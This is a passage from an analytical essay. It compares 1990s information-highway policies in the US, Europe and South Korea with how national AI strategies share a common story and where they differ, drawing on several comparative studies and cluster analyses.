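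Europe seems to have copied this vision, but its plans to open telecommunications markets were older. The Bangemann group first met after the American agenda came out, and in March 1994 Gore urged every country to adopt private investment, competition, open access, flexible regulation and universal service, according to the US telecommunications agency NTIA. But the Commission had proposed opening the markets in 1987, and in 1993 ministers agreed to end most monopolies on telephone calls by January 1998. The group cited the ministers' resolution, and CORDIS's *Bangemann Group report on the global information society* describes the group's advice as accelerating an "ongoing process".

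The report may have sped up the process somewhat. In late 1994, ministers extended the 1998 date to the networks themselves, a question the earlier agreement had left open. But equipment makers and large business customers had already been lobbying for this, and several of them had seats in the group.

### South Korea's broadband programme

South Korea also promised an information society, but its government did much more to bring it about. The Korea Information Infrastructure project, which began in the mid-1990s, built a national backbone and connected public institutions first. According to K-Developedia, 15,000 of them got broadband at 40 to 50 percent less than private providers charged. The World Bank's *Building Broadband* explains that companies took less risk in building the backbone because the state was a guaranteed first customer.

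The World Bank puts public investment in the project at more than $900 million, while ITIF, an American think tank, reports $24 billion for the public backbone alone. The lower figure is more credible because a separate fund that paid for much of the country's computing and network policy had only $7.8 billion between 1993 and 2002, almost half of it from companies. The higher figure may include private investment or the cost of plans that the government never carried out.

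For South Korea's lines to homes, ITIF counts $1.76 billion of cheap government loans between 2000 and 2005 and $14.5 billion of private investment. That is about 12 cents of public lending for each private dollar, compared with 2 to 4 cents of federal spending in the American agenda. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, since companies must repay loans, but they suggest that private companies provided most of the money even in South Korea.

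Household broadband take-up in South Korea rose from 27 percent in 2000 to 69 percent in 2002 and 94 percent in 2009, according to the World Bank's *Building broadband*. In the United States, only about a fifth of households had broadband in 2003. South Korea's housing was a large advantage, because more than half of its homes were apartments and a company could serve a whole building from equipment in the basement. Competition also mattered. The cable company Thrunet began selling broadband in 1998, and the new telephone company Hanaro followed in April 1999. Korea Telecom, the state-owned incumbent, had been relying on ISDN and on leasing lines to businesses, but it responded within months and soon had 800,000 broadband customers.

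The government added to these advantages with policies that one would not expect from market forces alone. It graded apartment buildings by the speed of their connections, gave computers to poor families and offered housewives week-long internet courses for about $30. In ten days, 70,000 women signed up for the courses. The government also licensed Hanaro to compete with Korea Telecom, which the state owned. A government interested only in Korea Telecom's profits would not have done that, so the decision is evidence that the vision influenced policy, although trade partners were also pressing South Korea to open its market. Some companies suffered under the policy. Thrunet went into receivership in 2003, and Hanaro ran into serious financial difficulty.

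### Ownership, regulation and finance

The strongest rival explanation for private ownership in the United States is that liberalisation was well under way before anyone proposed a superhighway. A legal settlement had broken up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984. In 1993 a federal court let Bell Atlantic offer television in its own region, which a 1984 law had forbidden. The NSF planned its withdrawal from the backbone before the administration had an agenda, and Congress passed the 1996 act by huge majorities when Gore's opponents controlled it. American companies would very probably have owned the network even with a different vision, or none.

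Gore's change of position also suggests that the vision did not steer the policy. The highway was originally meant to be a public work, and if that vision had steered the policy, the government would have built at least part of the network for ordinary homes. Instead, the vision changed to suit an industry that already owned the lines and did not want to compete with the state. Flichy may still be right that the vision made liberalisation easier, since it let a Democratic administration present deregulation as a route to better schools and hospitals. But his argument concerns how easily the policy passed and how officials justified it, and does not establish that the policy would have been different without the vision.

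Light regulation also predates the vision. In 1980 the FCC decided not to regulate computer services that ran over telephone lines as if they were telephone companies, and in 1983 it exempted them from the per-minute fees that long-distance carriers paid. Local telephone companies later asked the FCC to end that exemption for internet providers. It refused in 1997, when the administration was arguing that the private sector should lead online. The vision may have helped to preserve an existing rule that powerful firms opposed. American opponents of AI regulation still cite the period as a precedent.

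The discounts for schools and libraries are the clearest case of a vision steering policy. The 1993 Agenda for Action said the country could not accept a division into information "haves" and "have-nots", and the 1996 act turned this principle into a subsidy. Liberalisation does not predict such a subsidy, since competition was supposed to lower prices. Telephone companies had to pay for it, and critics called it the "Gore tax". Librarians and teachers had also lobbied for the money, but without the promise of a highway for everyone they would have had a much weaker case for making telephone companies connect classrooms.

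Comparing the United States with South Korea shows the limits of what a shared slogan can explain about finance. Both governments promised an information infrastructure that private companies would mostly build. South Korea added cheap loans, building standards and mass training, while the United States relied mostly on competition. Decades-old differences in industrial policy explain this at least as well as any difference between their visions of the future.

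### Architecture and uses

The official vision came too late to determine the internet's design. Hellige's (2003) chronology of network visions dates the protocol that joins different networks to 1973–74, Usenet to 1979–80, the web to 1989–90 and Gore's information superhighway to 1991–93. By 1994 some 20 million people were already using the internet. This was a form of lock-in, since a rival network would have had either to persuade them to switch or to connect to the internet itself.

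Governments that did choose an architecture mostly chose a different one from the internet's. The Bangemann group wanted ATM and ISDN, and South Korea first built its public network on ATM too. Between 1998 and 2002 South Korea replaced the network's core with routers, the equipment that directs internet traffic, and the World Bank credits the government with revising the project as the market changed. Time Warner similarly found in its Orlando trial of interactive television that it could deliver films with far fewer ATM switches. Its former executive adds that the trial showed that the mixture of fibre and coaxial cable that later carried the company's internet service worked, so spending on interactive television helped to build lines for the internet.

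The researchers' vision more plausibly steered the architecture. It was on record before the design spread, and the people who held it wrote the protocols. They wanted to share computers and exchange messages across networks that no single organisation controlled, which the internet lets people do. Technical need is a serious alternative explanation, because engineers joining several independent networks could not easily have put one operator in charge. But telephone companies faced much the same problem and preferred designs that kept control with the operator.

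The visions did little to determine how people used the network. Shopping, banking and films on demand arrived, as the cable companies had predicted, but films came to most homes years later and largely over the open internet. South Korean officials promoted online education and government services, which many people used, but share trading and games were as important in selling the first connections. In 2006 the country's telephone companies launched WiBro, a wireless service that the government had promoted. Officials predicted 5 million subscribers within three years, but it had only 200,000 in February 2009.

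The open network's early users were disappointed too, because the internet adopted their protocols but not their idea of who would run its services. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead, answered the Telecommunications Act with a declaration that governments had no sovereignty in cyberspace. In 1999 Kim warned that companies would try to bundle television, telephony and the internet under their own control. Cable and telephone companies soon sold such bundles, and a few large firms came to run most of the services people used on the open network.

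## The story national AI strategies share, and who wrote it

In the 1990s, European and South Korean officials adopted the American idea of an information highway but pursued it in their own ways. National AI strategies are more alike. If most governments tell the same story about AI, the story can't explain why their policies differ, a country's strategy may reveal little about what its people want from the technology, and it matters who wrote the story first.

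### Three steps in 14 documents

Bareis and Katzenbach found the common story in 14 documents, five from the United States and three each from China, France and Germany. They included documents that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 had officially labelled an AI strategy and that contained some measures for steering AI, with an exception for one American text from 2021. The documents vary in type. The Chinese ones are a development plan, an action plan for industry and a white paper on technical standards. The French ones are a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, a speech by President Emmanuel Macron and a web page. Two of the American documents are summaries of defence strategies, which helps explain why they dwell on rivals.

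The two scholars read all the documents without separating them by country and noted recurring themes. They grouped these under inevitability, necessity, uncertainty and leadership, then asked how they fitted together as a story. They focused more on how governments argue than on the funding or rules that governments announce. They do not report that a second person independently coded the same texts.

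The story begins with the claim that AI is inevitable. Some leaders describe AI as a break with all earlier history. President Trump said in 2018, "We're on the verge of new technological revolutions." Others present it as the continuation of a glorious past. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, presented machine learning as following earlier American achievements in oil and medicine. In both versions, AI arrives more or less by itself and people have to adapt.

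The strategies then present AI as necessary because rivals are advancing. The Chinese government called AI "a new focus of international competition", and the German government warned that in digital technology "the fast beat the slow". The US Defense Department predicted that failure to adopt AI would weaken alliances and lower living standards. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that these governments tie technology to the economy and the economy to the survival of society, so a country without AI seems to put everything at risk.

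In the last step of the story, the future is uncertain, so it needs leaders. Chinese officials hoped that AI would help with an ageing population and environmental limits, and called for strong leadership to carry out the plan. Kratsios wanted industry, universities and government to act together. Macron told his audience, "you can count on me". The story then leads to a different vision in each country, from French humanism to Chinese social order.

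### If AI is inevitable, what are leaders for?

Bareis and Katzenbach see a tension when a government describes AI as an unstoppable force, which leaves it little room to shape the technology, and then offers to shape it. They call the turn to leadership "a somewhat inconsistent departure" from the earlier description.

The two claims are compatible if they concern different things. A government can believe that someone will build powerful AI regardless of its policies, and that those policies will still determine whether its own country makes the technology or buys it. The step about rivals is consistent with this, since it treats the arrival of AI as certain but leaves open which country will lead. The claims would contradict each other if a government believed that its own country's future with AI was already fixed, but the passages that Bareis and Katzenbach quote rarely go that far.

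A better objection is that, in this story, governments can choose how to pursue AI but not whether to. It has no place for a country that would rather wait, or keep AI out of its courts. Governments also help make the forecast true. If ten of them fund AI because the other nine are doing so, much as Japan's rivals cited Japan in the 1980s, the technology will advance quickly. None of the ten could stop it alone, so AI really does look inevitable to each of them.

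### Coding a passage from Belgium

A passage near the start of Belgium's 2019 strategy shows how such coding works. The drafters first say that these are exciting times and that AI could give people more time for family and creativity. Then they warn that many countries are already investing heavily while Belgium may fall behind, and call on everyone to prepare.

| Step | Words that a first coder would mark | What a second coder might dispute |
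|---|---|---|
| AI is inevitable | "a future that is inevitably digital" | "Digital" covers much more than AI |
| AI is necessary because rivals are advancing | "we are at risk of falling behind" | The drafters compare levels of investment and name no rival |
| The future is uncertain and needs leaders | "It is time to be bold and ambitious" | The drafters express no uncertainty, and they address "all of us" rather than a leader |

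The first coder has the better case on the first two steps, because the whole document is about AI and falling behind implies a race of some kind. On the third step, the second coder is probably right. The drafters sound quite sure of the future and want the whole country to act. A text can contain either uncertainty or leadership as a theme without the other.

The order also differs, because the Belgian passage puts inevitability last, as the reason for preparing. Bareis and Katzenbach allow for this by saying that the story need not be linear. That is reasonable, but a reader who accepts the themes in any order, and counts half of the third step as the whole step, will find the story in almost any strategy.

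### Fear, hope and national pride

The same Belgian passage appears in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026), a study of emotional appeals, because it combines excitement and fear. The researchers read 22 strategies, 1,068 pages in all, that governments in 21 European countries published between September 2017 and February 2020. They also interviewed three policy experts who had helped write strategies, and one of the researchers sat on three drafting committees over six months.

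Bucher and colleagues found that drafters first attach values to AI by promising machines that serve people. Drafters then make the technology feel familiar and national. The Czech strategy credits the Czech writer Karel Čapek with the word "robot", the Finnish one reminds readers that they already ask their phones for advice, and the German one is subtitled "AI made in Germany". The technique they consider most important pairs a fear with a hope and then assigns someone to act. Danish officials, for example, warned that private investment in AI was lower than in Finland, Norway and Sweden, and elsewhere promised patients more individual treatment.

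To check their reading, the three scholars used VADER, a program that rates each sentence as positive, negative or neutral from the words in it. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but nearly every strategy had some negative ones. Iceland's drafters put their warnings near the beginning, while Belgium's and Austria's repeated them throughout. The check is weak because VADER's designers built it for social media, where the word "risk" usually expresses worry, whereas in a strategy it may belong to a routine sentence about risk assessment. Italy's negative sentences were especially intense, but the scholars read Italy's strategy and three others with the help of online translation tools, which may have changed the tone.

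Bucher and colleagues' interviews reveal more about what drafters wanted than about what readers felt or did, which the researchers don't claim to know. One adviser described the aim as "something like a political mandate for action", and officials turned strategies into videos and press material for the general public. This helps explain why governments describe AI as inevitable while also promising leadership. They would find it harder to ask for money if they called AI avoidable, and would have no use for a mandate if they called its effects uncontrollable.

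### Seventy-four strategies compared

Fourteen documents from four powerful countries can't show how common the story is. For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries and territories for public strategies in English. They found 74 national strategies, some of them updates of earlier ones, and three regional strategies, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic and Baltic countries.

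They read the texts and listed the goals, methods and principles that recurred. They then reread every text and recorded a 1 for each item they found and a 0 for each one they didn't, along with the wording that justified each decision.

| Item | National strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
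| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies encouraged public consultation. This fits the story that Bareis and Katzenbach describe, because a government that considers AI inevitable has less to consult the public about. The figure for national security fits less well, and suggests that Bareis and Katzenbach made military rivalry look more typical than it is by choosing large powers and two defence documents. However, Faveri and Bhasin note that governments may deal with security in separate strategies. Economic rivalry does seem typical, since 59 strategies aim at leadership.

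A 1 in this data can mean a funded programme or a passing remark. Spain's 2024 strategy scored 1 for research partly because it mentions that several universities have created new AI courses. Faveri and Bhasin recognise this problem for ethics and warn that governments may adopt ethical language without any commitment behind it.

Faveri and Bhasin have weaker evidence that the strategies converged than that they are alike. Policies converge when they become more alike over time, so a total for the whole period can't show convergence. They therefore counted how many strategies from each year contained each item and looked for rises and falls. But their data include 18 strategies from 2019 and only 5 from 2022. If all of those supported research, the count would fall from 18 to 5 even though support was universal in both years. They acknowledge this problem, but decided against percentages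 because some years had so few strategies. In 2017 there were three, so a single strategy would have changed the percentage by 33 points.

What they call divergence also depends on how one treats omissions. They regard the ambition to lead, which 59 of the 74 strategies include, as a point of convergence, and national security, which 15 include, as a point of divergence. Yet the split is the same size in both cases, because 59 strategies include the first goal and 59 omit the second. Human rights, which 23 include, is a better example of real disagreement because it is closer to an even split.

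### Why the texts are alike

The simplest explanation for the similarity is that governments face the same technology. AI research needs trained people, data and computers in every country, so it is unsurprising that nearly all governments support it. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists on which governments record the AI systems they use, adds that similar texts may come from similar administrative problems or from a limited vocabulary for describing AI. A shared technology doesn't explain why so many governments expect to lead in it, since few of them can. Some want a narrower lead, such as Kenya, which wants to be Africa's main centre for AI.

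Copying is a better explanation for the shared ambition. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that Canada, China and Finland, which published the first strategies in 2017, set the language that others adopted, but they leave the causes to future research. *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, by Singh, Dua and Shehu, describes a less orderly process in which AI policies spread upwards and sideways as well as down from the most powerful states. To prove copying, a researcher would need to find shared features that countries had no other reason to include. Support for research doesn't qualify, because countries have good reason to include it without copying each other. Faveri and Bhasin's list of common items was unlikely to capture features that would prove copying.

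Officials also have a motive to copy. Bucher and colleagues, drawing on earlier research and on what they saw in drafting committees, suggest that a familiar text protects its drafters from blame. If the policy fails, they can say they did what everyone else did. An unusual strategy gives opponents and lobbyists something to attack. Leaders can borrow rhetoric too. One adviser recalled a president who imposed the strategy's language for fear of missing the "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum had made popular.

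International organisations also supply templates. In December 2018 the European Commission asked every member state to have a strategy by mid-2019, and 2019 was the busiest year in Faveri and Bhasin's data. That same year the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published an outline of what such strategies cover. Of the three regions, Africa had the closest match between national strategies and the regional one. Faveri and Bhasin think governments with few AI specialists used the African Union's text as a foundation.

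Only the later African strategies can have drawn on the African Union's. The African Union published its strategy in July 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa Draft AI Policy* (2026), and Mauritius and Rwanda already had theirs by then. Either the African Union borrowed from its members, or they all relied on an older source.

National AI strategies may grow more alike, even if no country copies another, if drafters in many countries ask the same few chatbots for help. In April 2026 the South African government withdrew a draft AI policy about two weeks after publishing it. Journalists had found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University. The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, thought it most plausible that someone had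 included AI-generated citations without checking them, the news site iAfrica reported. The fabricated citations don't prove that a chatbot also wrote the policy, and the strategies of 2017 to 2020 were written too early for chatbots to explain their similarity.

### The visions of company leaders

Companies could also have supplied the story. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays by the heads of companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Sam Altman of OpenAI published *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long, the following month.

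Barkett finds four devices that AI company leaders share when they write about the future. First, they reject the role of prophet but still make prophecies. Amodei, for instance, says he dislikes it when company leaders talk like prophets, then predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Second, they present AGI as the next stage of history, as when Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age". Third, they acknowledge risks but keep their optimistic forecast. Fourth, they describe a future that humanity can't reach without companies like theirs, while hardly mentioning the companies.

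The first of these devices is doubtful in Altman's case. Barkett's evidence is a short passage in which Altman concedes that the story will not be entirely positive. Altman admits risk there but doesn't disclaim prophecy. Barkett also treats Amodei's list of five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of the physical world and the need for data, as a way to make optimism sound calculated. Amodei may just as well have meant them as reasons to expect slower progress.

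Barkett argues that choice alone does not explain why two competitors with every incentive to sound different tell the same story. In Barkett's view, any firm at the frontier of a dangerous and lucrative technology needs to justify its authority, and this position pushes its leaders towards the same vision. Barkett concedes that imitation and market pressure may have contributed, and that no comparable firm has a different vision against which to test the idea. The two firms are also less independent than the argument requires. Amodei led research at OpenAI before he left to help found Anthropic, and the firms' leaders may share a view of history because they once worked together.

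Like the government story, the essays treat AI as inevitable, but they give companies much of the leading role that governments reserve for themselves. The essays can't be the source of that story, because Bareis and Katzenbach found it in documents from several years earlier. Companies may still have supplied earlier versions, and one of the American documents records a White House summit with industry in 2018. For now, the essays are vanguard visions. Drafting records and lobbying files, like those on the EU's AI rules, would be better evidence of company influence than similar texts.

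### Disagreement inside each country

Many people who work on AI reject parts of the story. Three communication researchers interviewed 40 experts from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany. They found the idea of an AI race in all three countries, usually with a fear of being left behind, but they also found competing visions within each country.

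In Germany, government officials, industry associations and some campaign groups hoped that well-regulated innovation would make the country digitally independent. Companies and trade unions wanted narrower rules for particular uses and more cooperation across borders. A looser group, started by academics, described AI as a tool that people must keep under control. American officials and companies spoke of dominance, and companies also wanted to lead on regulation themselves. Academics, campaigners, journalists and some of the industry's own researchers disagreed. One of these critics compared AI to a hammer, which does nothing on its own. This contradicts the first step in the common story, in which the technology arrives by itself.

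Chinese experts were more united in hoping that AI could solve social problems, though some complained that state support favours large companies over small, inventive teams, and that the industry chases whatever the government or investors want that year. No Chinese journalists or campaigners took part, so there may be more disagreement in China than the researchers heard. Because the researchers found some participants through other participants, the interviews can't show how common each view is.

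These findings make it harder to treat a strategy as a sociotechnical imaginary, which a group has to hold collectively. The American documents of 2018 and 2019 express the vision of officials and companies, but many AI researchers in the country imagine something else. Bacchi's question about which collective is doing the imagining therefore applies even if we consider only specialists and not the wider public.

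### What a template can still reveal

When national AI strategies follow the same template, the parts they share reveal almost nothing about the country that published each one. Governments still decide what to add to the template, and the rare additions are the most informative part of the text. Of 74 strategies, 71 support research, so learning that a strategy does so provides log₂(74/71), or about 0.06 bits of information, where one bit is what we learn from the toss of a fair coin. Only 23 include a human rights goal, so learning that a strategy has one provides log₂(74/23), or about 1.7 bits.

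A rare addition, though, may come from one enthusiastic official or a consultant rather than from a national vision. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) attributes the differences between American, Chinese and European policy to economic interests and to old stories about a people's identity and the proper role of government. By the timing test, those stories should appear in laws and speeches older than any AI strategy. LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures* analyses strategy texts and reports that governments combine their priorities in more ways than the American, European and Chinese models suggest.

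The nation may not be the right unit for comparing AI strategies. *Beyond the AI Cold War*, from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, describes a study of 200 American and Chinese policy documents from 2016 to July 2024. The researchers compared leading AI regions, such as California and Beijing, with less developed ones, such as Montana and Qinghai, and found common ground between local governments in the two countries. If Montana's plans turned out to resemble Qinghai's more than California's, the level of development would explain them better than any national vision.

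A government can borrow the wording of a promise and still intend to keep it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on countries' control over AI, concludes that strategies are more reliable evidence of what governments intend than of what they carry out. A government that copied its paragraph on research from a neighbour may fund more research than the neighbour does, and readers can check its budget to find out.

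## How the American, Chinese, European and other visions of AI differ

In their current strategies, American officials picture winning a race, Chinese officials picture AI in every part of the economy and government, and European officials picture building AI at home without giving up citizens' rights. The strategies differ in what good society their drafters picture, who is to build it, what they fear, and what role they give citizens. These views have shifted since the first strategies, sometimes, but not always, after an election.

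### The United States

Barack Obama's White House published the first American AI strategy documents in late 2016. They described a more productive country in which companies build AI while the government pays for basic research and checks that applications are safe and fair. Obama's economists feared that the gains would go to a few people, and recommended stronger unemployment insurance. The reports describe citizens mainly as workers who may need help.

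Donald Trump's first administration put more weight on competition with rivals. His 2019 order on AI has "Maintaining American Leadership" in its title. When the White House announced a strategy for critical technologies in 2020, it called American "dominance" in science and technology more important than ever.

Joe Biden's administration kept the goal of American leadership in AI but also proposed protections for citizens. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) set out five, including protection from algorithmic discrimination and the option of dealing with a human instead of a machine, but it had no legal force. In an executive order of October 2023, Biden listed fraud, bias, disinformation, job losses and threats to national security among AI's dangers. Under the order, companies would still build the technology, but federal agencies would write standards for it and the largest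 developers would have to report their safety tests.

Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. That July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in which three senior officials promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". Americans would discover new drugs and materials and read ancient scrolls that scholars had given up on. Private companies would build this future, while the government would remove rules, speed up permits for data centres and make sure that allies built on American technology. The officials most feared losing the AI race, which they compared to the space race, but they also worried about theft, misuse and ideologically biased chatbots. They promised that AI would complement people's work rather than replace it, but the plan also recommends rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs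 to AI.

Eight months later, the White House was presenting citizens as people to protect. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026) asked Congress to give parents more control over their children's use of AI, to stop data centres from raising household electricity bills, and to consider protecting people from digital copies of their voices and faces. Biden's blueprint had been concerned mainly with companies and agencies that use algorithms to make decisions about people. The 2026 framework sought to guard against government censorship, asking for a way to seek redress from federal agencies that censor expression on AI platforms. It also opposed creating any new federal body to regulate AI.

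Security then became a greater concern. In June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. In August the White House (2026) released its National Security Science and Technology Strategy, which describes adversaries who steal American technology and exploit supply chains. Willrich (2026) notes in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* that the strategy also warns of losing the advantage to China.

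On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The stated reason, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), is that today's systems "amplify human ingenuity" and do much more than imitate it. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the legal definition stayed the same for the time being and that the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the order alongside the president. The order is an almost pure example of a vision being performed in public. The public had taken part through a poll on the president's social network, where 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super" over "superior".

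### China

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2025 AI was to be "the main driving force for China's industrial upgrading and economic transformation", in the translation that the Stimson Center quotes. By 2030 China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation.

China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan describes an "intelligent society" with AI in schools, hospitals, courts and homes for the elderly. The state would set the direction and companies would do most of the building. Within months the science ministry had given leading firms a field each, such as self-driving cars for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. The plan reflects a fear of disorder and of missing a technological change that other countries were already exploiting.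 AI would improve public services and also help the state monitor citizens, partly by detecting shifts in the public's mood early. The plan calls AI's role in maintaining social stability irreplaceable. It also lists job losses and invasions of privacy among the risks.

The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses more on using AI than on inventing it. Officials want AI agents and smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The policy doesn't include a formula for the rate, so officials will find it easy to say they met the targets. It covers science, industry, consumption, well-being, government and international cooperation. It describes citizens as buyers of intelligent cars and household robots, pupils with AI tutors, and workers whose jobs may be at risk. Officials promise to assess that risk.

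The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction. In its October 2025 proposals for the plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for China to carry out AI Plus in full and to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. It also promised better laws and ethical rules for AI.

American export controls might explain why Chinese officials now stress applications of AI more than before, though the idea is older than the controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, and a government with few such chips and many factories would have reason to emphasise use, whatever kind of society it imagined. But China's 2017 plan already had long passages on AI in factories, farms and courts.

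### The European Union

The European Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018. A year later, experts it had appointed produced guidelines for "trustworthy AI", defined as lawful, ethical and robust. Their seven requirements include human oversight, privacy, transparency and fairness. They pictured a society much like the one Europeans already had, with machines designed to respect its rights. Companies and researchers would build the technology within public rules. The experts feared harm to people, and the Commission also feared that Europeans would reject a technology they did not trust. In this vision, citizens held rights and could seek redress for unfair treatment by AI systems.

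Trust was also a commercial argument from the beginning, because the Commission hoped that a reputation for safe products would help European firms compete. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, complained in 2019 that trustworthy AI was a marketing story invented by industry and that the group had watered down its "red lines", the uses of AI it would have ruled out. His complaint about the guidelines seems fair, but the EU's AI Act later banned some of the social scoring of citizens that he had wanted to rule out.

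Guy Paltieli read the AI strategies of several democracies as political texts and found that governments describe citizens as autonomous people who control their own data, but also expect them to share it for the common good. A hospital patient, for example, may have the right to withhold her records while officials count on enough patients not to. The two ideas are compatible only as long as sharing is voluntary and most people agree to it. Chinese planners did not face this problem in 2017 because they treated data mainly as a resource for the state and industry to collect.

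The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 shifted the Commission's focus to computing power, data, skills, industrial adoption and simpler rules. Public bodies and private investors are to build "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The main fear is now that Europe will depend on foreign technology and miss the growth that AI brings. The plan mostly describes citizens as workers who need AI skills or founders who need cheaper access to computers. That autumn, the Commission urged companies to consider AI first when solving a problem. It still promises trustworthy AI, which it presented in 2019 as the way to get people to use the technology, but by 2025 officials were treating complicated rules as one reason companies weren't using it.

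### Britain, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates

The table gives the main answers in the strategies of four other countries.

| Country | Society pictured | Who builds it | Main fear | Role of the citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Faster growth and better public services | Private firms, with public help on computing and data | Relying on AI that others make | User of services, whose data also help to build AI |
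| South Korea | One of the top three AI powers, with AI for everyone | Government and large companies together | Falling behind and depending on foreign models | User with a claim to access |
| India | Growth that reaches farmers, patients and pupils | Start-ups that use computers subsidised by the state | Exclusion, and systems that ignore Indian languages | Beneficiary |
| United Arab Emirates | A diversified economy and fast digital government | The state, its companies and foreign specialists | Few stated | Customer of the government |

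India's first strategy, from 2018, used the slogan "AI for All" and proposed the country as a "garage" where engineers would develop applications for the poorer 40 percent of the world. The IndiaAI Mission of 2024 kept the spirit of that slogan but put much more emphasis on owning computers and models. The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017 and offered the country as a test bed. Its residents can reasonably be described as customers, since nearly nine in ten are foreigners with no prospect of a vote.

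British and South Korean officials both fear depending on AI made elsewhere. Chatham House reports that middle powers are increasingly concerned about the legal risk of relying on foreign cloud and AI providers, especially American ones. Many are turning to domestic data centres and open-source models in response. Under the American plan, allies would ideally build on American technology, which is close to what those allies worry about. This difference can't come from a common template, because it depends on whether a country sells AI or buys it. A national vision isn't needed to explain it either, since any country that buys its AI abroad has reason to worry about the seller.

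### Four clusters in 56 countries

Commentators often sort AI strategies into American, European and Chinese models. Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers, founders of the AI policy database x.Machina, tested this in LSE Business Review by comparing the latest flagship strategies of 56 countries. *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) counts more than 80 countries with strategies by mid-2025, so the comparison covers at most 70 percent of them.

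Researchers scored government texts on AI on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scores depend on meaning rather than keywords, so two governments can get similar scores even if they use different words. A program then grouped countries with similar scores into four clusters.

| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, Britain, Australia, Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, Sweden, Bangladesh, Brazil, Ethiopia |
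| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, New Zealand, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Greece, Lithuania, Argentina, Peru |
| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

None of the four clusters matches a familiar bloc, and EU members appear in all of them. China is grouped with Japan and India, though diplomats would not describe either as following a Chinese model, and Germany is grouped with Saudi Arabia. Antoine and Chalmers explain that the three models address different questions. "American innovation" describes what AI should deliver, while "European regulation" describes how to govern it, and a country can want both.

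The clusters are good evidence that national strategies do not divide into three blocs by the topics they discuss. They are weaker evidence about visions, because none of the eight themes covers who should build AI, what officials fear or what they expect of citizens. Germany and Saudi Arabia, for example, can devote the same share of their texts to ethics and still disagree about whether a citizen may sue the government.

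The scores also seem to measure how much a government discusses a theme, not which side it takes. The American plan falls in a cluster with "climate" in its name, although officials use the plan to reject "radical climate dogma" and recommend deleting references to climate change from the federal guidelines on AI risk. Danish officials who wanted to use AI to cut emissions could well have received a similar score for the opposite policy.

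Comparing each country's latest strategy is also difficult because the documents were written at different times. Many date from 2019, and some countries have published nothing comparable since, so the comparison probably sets texts written before ChatGPT beside an American plan written almost three years after its release. A difference between two countries' strategies may therefore reflect only when they were written.

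Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (2023) sorted the same kind of document differently, rating 34 countries high, medium or low on six attributes, such as how fully they dealt with data management. The United States was high on all six and Canada low on all six. Only three pairs of countries had identical profiles: Belgium and Britain, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the Emirates. Antoine and Chalmers also group Belgium with Britain, but they separate Sweden from the Emirates.

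The small number of identical pairs does not show that every country has its own vision, because random choices would also produce few. Six attributes with three levels each allow 3⁶ = 729 profiles, and 34 countries form 34 × 33 ÷ 2 = 561 pairs. If governments had chosen their levels at random, we would expect about 561 ÷ 729, or 0.8, matching pairs. There were three, so the governments were if anything somewhat more alike than chance would make them.

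*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) gives more support to the idea that visions of AI differ by geopolitical bloc. It identifies twelve objectives in national strategies and plots how much each country emphasizes them. It reports visible groups of countries that match governance models from earlier research, and finds national security most prominent in the United States, China and aligned nations. Its findings differ from Antoine and Chalmers's partly because it tracked security, where one would expect blocs to appear, and they had no theme for it. Someone who already has the governance models in mind may also be quicker to see them in a chart.

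### How the choice of document moves a country

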